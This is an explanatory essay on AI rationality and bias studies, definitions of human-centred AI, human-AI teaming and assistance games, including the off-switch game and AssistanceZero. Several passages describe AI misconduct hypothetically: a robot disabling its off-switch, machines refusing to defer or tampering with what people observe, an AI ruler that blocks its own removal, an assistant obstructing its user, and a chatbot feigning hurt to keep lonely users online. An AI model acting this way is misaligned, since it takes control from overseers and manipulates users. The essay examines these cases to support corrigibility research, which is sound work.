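A right answer to a famous problem is weak evidence that a model reasons well. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev was right in all 500 attempts at a well-known problem of the same kind as Linda's, but wrong in all 500 attempts at an adapted version. The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 answers, 54% of which were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven of these scenarios and always wrong on nine.

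Tversky and Kahneman, by contrast, found similar error rates in several variations of their problem. Jev therefore breaks the same rule as people do, but its errors follow a different pattern. Its makers may have trained it on the famous version, but Imperatrice and colleagues point out that their results don't establish this.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes another way to detect a memorised answer. Its version of the Linda problem states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. This change makes the usual answer, "bank teller", wrong.

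Chosen answers can also hide a bias. In a classic experiment on framing, the share of people who preferred a certain outcome to a gamble fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from gains to losses. The same change raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points, yet the share of its answers that chose the certain outcome fell only from 100% to 97%, which looks almost perfectly rational. The shift in probability would matter to a company whose software acts on Jev's answer only when the probability is high enough.

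### Are their choices consistent?

A rational agent needs consistent preferences. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, or no set of utilities can describe its choices.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, on the subjects of religions, animals, countries and policies. The researchers worked out a single ranking from some of each model's choices, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and subject. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, in that an outcome a model ranks highly may not work as an incentive.

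*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion using a stricter test. Models don't always give the same answer, so the test uses *p*, the probability of choosing one option over another. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then

p(A over C) ≥ max(p(A over B), p(B over C))

If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models tested broke this rule significantly often, and random variation around a single ranking could not explain the pattern.

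These results are compatible. If the model chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would break the rule, but the ranking A, B, C would still predict its usual choice in every pair. A single ranking therefore summarizes these models' choices well, but doesn't fully describe how they make them. People break the rule too, so breaking it doesn't show that the models are unlike people.

### A different kind of intelligence

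Some researchers conclude that people are the wrong comparison. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) propose a "Copernican view". People have put human intelligence at the centre of thought, much as astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Klowden and Tao suggest treating human and artificial intelligence as different "planets" in the same category, with neither at the centre. They reject both the idea that human thought has a special quality no machine could have and the idea that machines will soon make human thought worthless.

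Klowden and Tao give an example of the difference from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that passed a formal check but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. Klowden and Tao worry that programs trained only for correctness will produce "odorless" proofs, which are valid but give readers little insight. Judged only by correctness, such a program is an excellent rational agent, but mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true.

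In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. They argue that an idealised model has more possible internal distinctions than any language has finite descriptions. But this is equally true of an idealised brain or weather system, so it doesn't show that the models are alien. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use such distinctions.

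They also describe an opposing view, the "persona selection model" of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. On this view, a language model learns to simulate many characters by predicting human text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, people can understand the assistant's beliefs, goals and habits in roughly human terms. This would explain why a persona prompt can change a model's behaviour so much.

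The evidence on biases doesn't settle the matter. Anchoring fits the idea of a human-like character, but reversed framing fits it less well, unless training has taught the assistant to overcorrect for a familiar human mistake. Both views could also be partly right, because one is mainly about the character and the other about the machinery that produces it. Maia-2, for example, plays a beginner's moves, but its internal activity seems unlike a beginner's.

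### Can one system satisfy both definitions?

An answer can be both human-like and rational only if people already do what is best or the performance measure rewards resembling them. Neither condition holds for the original Linda question. The correct answer is (a), but people typically choose (b), so a machine cannot satisfy both definitions.

A single system can do better by treating these as separate tasks. It should answer (a) when asked which statement is more probable and (b) when asked what most people would say. Both answers are rational. To give the second, the system needs a good model of human error, but it doesn't need to make the error itself. This satisfies the definition of acting humanly when the task calls for it, but not the definition of thinking humanly, which requires the system to reach (b) by the same steps as a person.

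Current language models don't cleanly separate imitating people from answering rationally. An irrelevant number shifts their estimates even when nobody has asked them to imitate anyone. Developers therefore have to decide which aim comes first for each use. If a model is simulating a participant in a psychology experiment, the number should affect its estimates as it affects people's, but a model giving financial advice should ignore it.

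## What human-centred AI is said to be

The idea behind human-centred AI is older than the name. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a research programme to augment human intellect, by which he meant making people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single system, so a better tool could improve the system without any change in the person's brain. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and asked how civilisation would have developed if every pencil had been that hard to write with.

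*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) calls Ben Shneiderman's work the most comprehensive modern version of Engelbart's vision. Shneiderman has defended that vision for decades, including in a 1997 debate with Pattie Maes about whether users should control software directly or let it act for them.

### Emulating people or building something useful

Shneiderman says AI research has two goals. Xu (2026) calls them emulation and application in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*. Researchers pursuing emulation try to reproduce human thought, perception and movement so that machines do tasks as well as people or better. Those pursuing application try to build widely used products that extend people's abilities and leave people in charge.

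To automate laundry, an engineer with the first goal might build a humanoid robot that scrubs shirts at a sink, while an engineer with the second would build a washing machine. Shneiderman thinks that confusing the goals leads designers to build humanoid robots where an appliance would do, or autonomous systems where a person should supervise. He also objects to calling computers teammates, though other researchers defend the word.

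These goals don't correspond to the columns of Russell and Norvig's grid. Emulation covers both copying people (human-like AI) and matching their results (human-level AI). Application concerns what a system is for, and a useful product may work in a human-like way, a rational way or neither.

### Control and automation

Engineers have often assumed that the more a machine does, the less its user controls. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

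Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on two separate scales instead of a single one, so a device can be high or low on each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano: the player does everything, and wants to | Phone camera: it sets focus and exposure, while the user frames the picture and can change the settings |
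| **Low human control** | Clock: a simple device that runs by itself | Airbag: it inflates too fast for anyone to intervene |

The top right-hand cell is usually the goal, but Shneiderman accepts that some devices belong elsewhere. An airbag has to inflate too quickly for anyone to approve it, and automating a piano would defeat the purpose of playing it.

He also describes four designs for a device that gives hospital patients pain relief. The simplest is a drip that delivers a fixed amount of morphine. A more automated version chooses doses from the time of day and sensor readings, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with a lockout between doses, typically six to ten minutes, to prevent an overdose. In the fourth, which Shneiderman prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but the machine calculates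 a suitable dose, explains its limits, and reports to a control centre where staff monitor hundreds of such devices.

The fourth design combines high automation with high control by dividing up the task. The patient decides when to ask for relief, and the machine sets the dose. The old trade-off remains for the size of the dose, over which the patient arguably has less control than in the third design. But Shneiderman's point holds for the task as a whole, because automating one part can give a person better control of the result. For example, a photographer who doesn't have to set the exposure can pay more attention to the picture.

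The framework is hard to apply with precision because there is no agreed way to measure either dimension. Shneiderman gives spell-checking as an example of automation that preserves the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both dimensions. Shneiderman lists objective measures as future work.

Too much automation or too much human control can be dangerous. Boeing gave its 737 MAX an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down, left it out of the pilots' manual, and didn't train them to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed. Self-cleaning ovens limit human control by locking their doors above 600°F (about 315°C) so that no one can open them. Human-centred design in Shneiderman's sense sometimes takes control away from the user.

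### What the definitions require

Many researchers write about human-centred AI without defining it. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, reviewed 109 papers on the subject and found no definition in about two thirds of them. They collected nine commonly used definitions from the rest, then wrote their own, in which human-centred AI "seeks to augment human capabilities while maintaining human control".

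Capel and Brereton (2023) also found considerable ambiguity. According to Xu, they analysed over 250 studies and found four main themes: explaining what AI systems do, designing and evaluating them with human-centred methods, teaming people with AI, and ethics. These are topics of research, and a system could do well on one while neglecting the others.

Xu's account has nine principles, including augmentation, human control, collaboration led by people, and ethical alignment, which means fitting human values and social norms. Xu also quotes a 2025 definition by Desolda and colleagues, which requires developers to involve users in designing, developing and evaluating a system, with the aim of improving people's performance and satisfaction.

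*Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (2025), a review in the journal JMIR Human Factors, describes human-centred AI as amplifying human abilities instead of replacing them. Of the 1,035 articles its searches found, 14 met its criteria, and only three of those used established human-centred design methods. The review concludes that current principles are often too vague to put into practice, and recommends that developers involve users early.

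The table shows which of these accounts require four things that people often associate with the term.

| Account | Shared goals | Complementary roles | Human control | User participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capel and Brereton's map | Not a main theme | Not a main theme, though teaming is | Not a main theme | Part of some design research |
| Schmager and colleagues | No | No, only augmentation | Yes | Yes, through human-centred design |
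| Xu | No | Yes | Yes, including the final decision | Yes, as part of ethical alignment |
| Desolda and colleagues | No, the system serves its users' goals | No | No | Yes |
| JMIR review | No | No, only augmentation | No | Recommended |

These definitions require a system to serve people's goals or respect their values, which a camera can do without having any goals. None requires the system to share a goal with its user. Only Xu clearly calls for complementary roles, in which people supply judgement, creativity and empathy, and AI compensates for their limited memory and attention.

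*What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) lists 26 attributes of human-centredness and emphasises users' needs, human values, ethics and autonomy. Unless a system must have all 26, two systems could both be called human-centred but share few of them.

### Does the term exclude anything?

Guest (2025) argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that all AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a technology appears to do some of a person's mental work, so even an abacus can count. People are always involved in such a relationship, as users, as the model for the machine, or as hidden workers who keep it running. If all AI is human-centred, the term is not useful for distinguishing some AI from the rest.

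Guest then sorts these relationships by their effect on people. Enhancement is beneficial, replacement is neutral, and displacement is harmful because it destroys skills or prevents people from learning them. The same device can fall into different groups. An adult who already knows arithmetic saves time with a calculator and loses nothing, but a child who uses one instead of learning to add is worse off.

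Guest is right that every AI system involves people, but advocates of human-centred AI usually mean that it should *serve* them. Something can involve people without serving them, as a land mine does. The sorting by effect is more helpful because it shows that whether a calculator is human-centred depends on who will use it and what they already know.

Shneiderman presents the modern lift as a model of good design, since passengers choose the floor and can see the lift's progress while automatic systems keep them safe. But the lift also replaced its human operator, so two of the nine definitions that Schmager and colleagues collected would exclude it if taken literally. Yvonne Rogers's definition asks for AI that enhances people's capacities "rather than replacing them through automation", and Xu's, from 2019, says that AI should "not replace humans".

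A defender could say that the lift is human-centred because it gives passengers more control, and that far more people ride in lifts than ever operated them. This is a reasonable argument for lifts, but it means that whether something is human-centred depends on whose interests count. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a proposal by James Landay that AI should be centred on users, communities and society. For example, a navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street may serve all its users but fail the people who live there.

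A later review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025), lists automation and AI autonomy among the purposes of human-centred AI, alongside augmentation. If all three qualify, few systems can be excluded because of their purpose, and the definition has to rely on other requirements, such as oversight and safety.

A warehouse system might set each worker's pace and give them no way to question it. Its seller could claim that it enhances human performance, since each worker packs more boxes. The system would fail a definition that requires control or participation if the workers must have them, but it might pass if the manager's control is enough.

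Even adjustable settings might not help warehouse workers much. *Problematizing "Empowerment" in HCAI* (2023) objects that talk of empowering users tends to assume they have already lost the choice to refuse the system. A worker who can change the display colour or the order of tasks may have had no say in whether the warehouse adopted the system.

The label "human-centred" therefore rules out little by itself. Definitions that require control or participation rule out more, but only if they specify who must have control and over which decisions.

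### Why the grid doesn't settle the matter

Human-like and rational systems can each be human-centred or fail to be.

| | Human-centred | Not human-centred |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | A simulated patient who forgets and misunderstands things, so that medical students can practise difficult conversations | A companion chatbot that imitates hurt feelings to stop a lonely user from logging off |
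| **Rational** | A pain-relief device that calculates doses, which patients can request and staff can check | A video app that selects whatever keeps people watching longest and gives them no way to change its aim |

The simulated patient has to make human mistakes to be useful, while the pain-relief device has to avoid them. The video app may be an excellent rational agent, since its performance measure is viewing time and it scores well on that. Its makers could make it much more human-centred, and just as rational, by keeping the same method of selection but letting each user set the measure, for instance "show me the day's main news in ten minutes, then stop".

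The two questions overlap, because some definitions of human-centred AI retain the older sense of AI modelled on people. Xu's 2019 definition includes making technology "more like human intelligence", and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI includes drawing "inspiration from human beings" among its aims. A calculator-like program that served people well could fail to meet Xu's definition. Xu's nine principles of 2026 don't include resemblance to people, so they are easier to apply to useful machines that aren't humanlike.

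### Should a machine seem human?

A system can present itself as human whether or not it thinks like a human. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against letting AI systems pass as people in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic. He compared such systems to counterfeit money, which cheats whoever accepts it and, in large enough amounts, makes everyone distrust money. He argued that if people can't tell whether they are dealing with a person, they can't trust one another enough to sustain a free society. He wanted heavy penalties for making counterfeit people or passing them on.

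People can trust a machine too much even when they know it is a machine. A person who speaks fluently about medicine has usually studied it, but fluency is a much weaker sign of competence in a language model, which can write a confident paragraph about a drug that doesn't exist. Names can also mislead. Shneiderman reports criticism that calling Tesla's driver-assistance system "Autopilot" may encourage drivers to pay less attention. He also questions IBM's advice that an AI system should form "a full emotional bond" with its user.

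The first argument for human-like presentation is that it makes machines easier to use. Almost everyone can hold a conversation, so people need little instruction to use a machine that converses. This matters most to people who find menus and keyboards difficult, such as those with poor eyesight.

Another argument is that people find human-like behaviour easier to predict. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of papers on whether machines can work out what others believe and want, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) suggest that engineers could learn from human biases. They argue that these biases foster trust and help people work out more quickly what someone else will think or do next. But they also suggest that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be AI's ultimate goal, since avoiding it may make people less inclined to attribute human qualities to machines.

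The argument from predictability works only if the machine behaves like a person as well as sounding like one. Someone who judged GPT-5 by its human manner, for example, would not have guessed how uneven its abilities were. A human manner is safer when the machine's limits are easy to see.

Ease of use is the better argument for making AI human-like, and it doesn't require deception. A car's navigation system speaks in a human voice, but drivers know it is a machine. Designers can therefore build machines that converse, which brings most of the benefit, without letting them pass as people.

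EU law takes roughly this position. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since August 2026, with an exception for some law-enforcement systems. It doesn't forbid a human voice, a name or a friendly manner.

China regulates the relationship between users and AI as well as disclosure. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally, and final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to tell users that they were interacting with AI, remind them after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and intervene if they showed signs of dependence. The chatbot that imitates hurt feelings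 could comply with the duty to disclose but would conflict with the duty to let users leave.

Disclosure deals with Dennett's worry better than it deals with misplaced trust. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she still asked him to leave the room.

### Is human control the point, or a means?

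Shneiderman's examples suggest that control matters for different reasons. People play the piano because they want to do it themselves, so control is part of what they value. Patients need control over pain relief because only they can feel the pain, so control is a means to better treatment. But in a crash, a driver's control over the airbag would only interfere.

Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2025), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, treat human control as a means to other goals. Their framework is a hierarchy in which each level serves the one above. Enhancing human abilities is among the goals at the top, and human control is one of eight principles below them. A strict reading would justify control only where it serves those goals. Xu's 2026 account is firmer about control, describing an "enduring requirement that humans retain ultimate decision rights".

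The difference matters if machines come to make better decisions than people. Leaders of AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

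According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd". He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

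Suppose an AI system set a country's taxes, and almost everyone agreed that they were better off, but nobody could change its decisions or switch it off. This system would be human-centred if the term means only that AI improves people's lives. It would fail Schmager and colleagues' definition, which requires people to keep control. It would probably also fail another of the nine definitions they collected, from the European Commission's expert group, under which AI should improve both "human welfare and freedom".

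Someone who regards control as a means could reply that people might freely vote to hand over these decisions, and that overruling the vote would hardly respect their control. But if the vote is irrevocable, voters exercise control once and then everyone loses it, including people who were too young to vote.

The most plausible view is that AI is human-centred partly because people can decide what to delegate to it and take it back, while control over each action is only a means to an end. This explains why an airbag can be human-centred although the driver can't control it in a crash, since people decide whether to fit airbags, and they test them and recall faulty ones. It also supports Amodei's distinction between a self-driving car and an AI that governs society. The car's passenger chooses the destination and the authorities can take the car off the road, but an AI that governed society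 might decide whether anyone could remove it.

People can formally keep the power to take decisions back from an automated system but become unable to use it. Shneiderman lists two unsolved problems with automation: people lose skills they no longer use, and they find it hard to stay alert when they rarely have to act. A hospital may keep the right to switch off its automated pain-relief devices long after its nurses have forgotten how to set the doses by hand.

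## Must people and machines share goals?

The common definitions of human-centred AI don't require a machine to share its user's goals, but definitions of human-AI teams usually do. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on what "sharing a goal" means, and people use the phrase in at least four senses.

### Four senses of a shared goal

Ana, for example, has coffee at eight every morning and owns a kitchen robot. When we say the robot wants something, we mean only that it chooses actions that tend to bring that thing about.

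In the weakest sense, Ana and the robot share a goal if both want the same outcome. A robot programmed to have coffee on the table at eight meets this condition, but it will keep making coffee even if Ana gives up drinking it. The outcome must also specify who gets the coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot could learn from people's behaviour that they desire coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" If Ana and the robot both wanted to drink the last cup, they would compete for it.

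A robot can instead get its goal from Ana. It makes coffee because she asked for it, and if she asks for tea, it makes tea.

Their payoffs can also rise and fall together. Suppose breakfast is worth 5 to Ana with coffee and 2 with tea, and the robot's performance measure assigns the same scores. The robot then does well exactly when she does, even if it doesn't yet know which drink she prefers. Payoffs that only partly match are less reliable. A firm that leases her the robot for 20p a cup profits from every cup she enjoys, but also from the fifth cup, which keeps her awake.

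The most demanding sense of sharing a goal is a joint intention, in which each party is committed to the other's part as well as its own. Ana and the robot intend to make breakfast together, so the robot is still committed to Ana's part after it has made the coffee.

| Sense | If Ana now prefers tea | If Ana burns the toast |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | The robot still makes coffee | It does nothing |
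| Goal taken over from Ana | It makes tea when she asks | It helps if she asks |
| Matching payoffs | It makes tea once it learns what she prefers | It helps if this improves her breakfast |
| Joint intention | They change the plan together | It helps, because breakfast is their joint task |

### What a joint intention requires

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of joint intention in 1992. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three main features: the participants respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other.

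Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds joint intentions out of ordinary individual ones. Two friends share an intention to travel to Boston together if these conditions hold:

- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
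- Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal.
- All of this is largely out in the open.

Bratman presents these conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary. Coordination alone doesn't meet them. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together. But the friends can have different reasons for the trip, so even a joint intention doesn't require them to share all their goals.

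Bratman describes intentions by their function. An intention makes someone look for the means to carry it out, rules out conflicting plans, and stays in place unless there is a reason to reconsider. If that is all an intention is, a program could in principle have one without human feelings. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* notes that some computational models use only individual intentions, while several philosophers think that acting together requires something more.

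The SharedPlans model is one attempt to make joint activity precise enough for computers. Grosz and Kraus (1993), in *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities*, write that it has the features Bratman's account requires. They later define collaboration as a special type of coordinated activity in which participants work jointly to satisfy a shared goal (Grosz and Kraus, 1996). They had in mind teams of people and computers, but many of today's systems fall well short of this kind of collaboration. A program that suggests a label for a photograph, for example, doesn't adjust its plans to the user's or help when the user gets stuck.

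### Common goals in definitions of teams

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote a definition from an earlier review of research on human-AI teaming. Under this definition, people and partly autonomous AI systems act as team members, have "unique and complementary capabilities", and work interdependently towards a common goal. They also have to adapt their roles, communicate, share their intentions and trust each other. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, also define collaboration by a common goal, but say the field still lacks a unified definition.

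Hughes and Habli object that the definition leaves unclear what it means to share a goal with an AI, and whether the goal should belong to the team as a whole or to a particular task. In a rescue, for instance, a drone's task might be to find people, while the team's goal is to get them out alive.

They then reviewed 53 papers describing 54 experiments. They classified each team by how its members depended on one another, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led, and how they communicated. Five types of team covered 42 of the experiments.

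| Type | Experiments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI suggests what an image shows, and a person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator photograph targets |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | A person and an AI each do the cooking steps that the other can't |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | A person and an AI try to score goals in a video game |
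| Group equanimity | 3 | Several people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict reading of the definition would exclude 25 experiments, or 46%. It would exclude the 18 AI assistants because they are only tools, and the seven experiments in the last two rows because people and AI have interchangeable roles in them.

Neither reason concerns goals. Requiring a common goal seems to exclude almost nothing, because an experimenter can always name one for the pair, such as winning the game or classifying the images correctly. The image classifier shares the person's goal only in the weakest sense, in that its developers trained it to produce the correct labels the person wants.

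### Teammate or tool

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out what automation would need to be a "team player". The parties to a joint activity have to agree to work together, be able to predict each other, be open to each other's direction, and maintain common ground, meaning the shared knowledge they need to understand each other. As part of the agreement, each party must warn the others if it can no longer do its part. If Ana's robot runs out of coffee beans at seven, it should tell her then rather than leave her to discover it at eight.

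According to Xu, Shneiderman objects to calling AI a teammate because the idea may weaken human oversight. A nurse who thinks of a dosing program as an experienced colleague may hesitate to overrule it. The word "teammate" can also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, since a program can't answer for one as a colleague can. Xu takes the middle position that AI can be both a tool and a collaborator, as long as people lead and keep the final authority.

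Part of this dispute is only about what "teammate" means. Hughes and Habli warn that someone generous enough could find team-like qualities even in a car or a calculator. Three of Klein and colleagues' requirements would also improve a tool, since people benefit from tools they can predict, direct and understand.

The main disagreement is about the commitment to work together. When people make this commitment, it usually binds both of them, and one who quits halfway through a job owes the other an explanation. A person should be free to stop working with a machine at any time without explaining why. In human-centred AI, the duties should therefore fall mostly on the machine, which should be designed to warn its user of problems. This keeps most of the benefits of teamwork without putting the user under an obligation to the machine.

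### Pursuing goals the machine doesn't know

Stuart Russell reaches a similar one-sided arrangement by asking whose goals a machine should pursue. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that AI researchers took a sensible definition of human intelligence, success at achieving one's own objectives, and wrongly applied it to machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines are not. Russell proposes three principles instead:

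- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell's second principle, that the robot starts out uncertain about what people want, is the unusual one. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it's switched off. Russell's uncertain robot treats a request for coffee as evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot had assumed. It doesn't know how much the person values the vase on the way to the kitchen, so it generally leaves the vase alone.

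Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, turned this idea into a mathematical model that researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and works as follows:

- At the start, chance determines the state of the world and the value of θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value is.
- In each turn *t*, the human takes an action aᴴ and the robot takes an action aᴿ, and each sees what the other did.
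- Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state *s*, both actions, and what the human wants.
- The robot uses the human's actions to improve its estimate of θ.

The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward:

J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

Here E means the average over everything uncertain, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The players share a goal in the sense that they receive the same payoffs. The robot doesn't have to want coffee, and at first it may not know that coffee earns the reward.

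### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) works out the case where θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth $1.02, instead of one of each, worth $1.00. But a robot that assumes the human is acting as if alone can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5, and its best guess is 0.25.

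| Human makes | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples ($1.02) | θ is probably around 0.25 | 90 staples ($45.90) | $46.92 |
| 1 of each ($1.00) | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each ($50.00) | $51.00 |

The human should therefore give up two cents to teach the robot something worth more than four dollars. In the best pair of strategies, the human makes this trade whenever the preference is weak enough. Staples alone bring in 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), while an even mixture brings in 51, so the mixture is better once θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning, it stops being better above 51/92, or about 0.55.

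The common reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to program either behaviour. But the example also shows that a robot can misread its user if it assumes that people act as though it weren't there.

### When the machine should defer

Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose Ana's robot is thinking of booking her a holiday. It gives a 60% chance that the holiday is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it books without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it proposes the holiday and Ana stops it exactly when she would dislike the trip, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if *U* is the value of acting,

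E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left-hand side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right-hand side is the best the robot can do by itself. If the robot already knows *U*, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by asking.

This argument assumes that people choose correctly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) therefore extends the model to people who act irrationally. If Ana gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the value of asking her falls to 6 − 10*e*. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, asking is worth less than 2, and the robot does better by booking without asking.

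Another objection is that people and machines may know different things. If the robot knows that a road is closed and Ana doesn't, she might stop it from taking a sensible detour. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine always has an incentive to defer if the human knows everything the machine knows, but has none if the machine knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. The paper also cites work showing that a machine in an assistance game may have a reason to tamper with what people observe.

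A defender could reply that a machine refusing to defer in such cases is still doing what is best for the person. This reply is true within the model, but it treats human control only as a means to good results. Anyone who thinks people should be able to take back a decision, even if they then decide badly, needs a rule beyond the common payoff.

In some cases, a person can't correct the machine at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot initially assigns an 80% probability to B.

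The person puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the probability of A is now

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

Since B is still more likely, the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person could not have stopped it, because putting a block on top themselves would only have confirmed the robot's mistake. The robot and the person had the same payoff throughout.

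The robot can solve this problem by taking into account that the person is trying to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Earlier researchers worried that such a robot would make mistakes with people who weren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that even then, the robot responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

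### Solving larger games

Assistance games have been slow to move beyond toy examples because finding the best strategies takes far too much computation in most cases, and because the machine needs an accurate model of how people behave.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made progress on both with a version of Minecraft in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20. The program's neural network predicts the plan and the player's next actions, and the program uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

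Training it required a simulated player. Simulated players trained only to maximise the reward built houses faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly, while those trained only to imitate people's recorded actions predicted them well but built too slowly. The best training partner combined imitation with planning.

With this simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut them only to 241. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

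One of the failed designs shows why the person and the assistant must share the same payoff. The researchers tried rewarding an assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself. They warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. Both would still be working toward the same house, but the assistant would get no reward for the blocks the person placed.

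The results are good evidence that the method can work on large problems with a clear measure of success. They don't show that it beats training on human ratings, the usual method for language models, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test that method in Minecraft. The researchers suggest applying assistance games to language models by treating each message as an action, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear.

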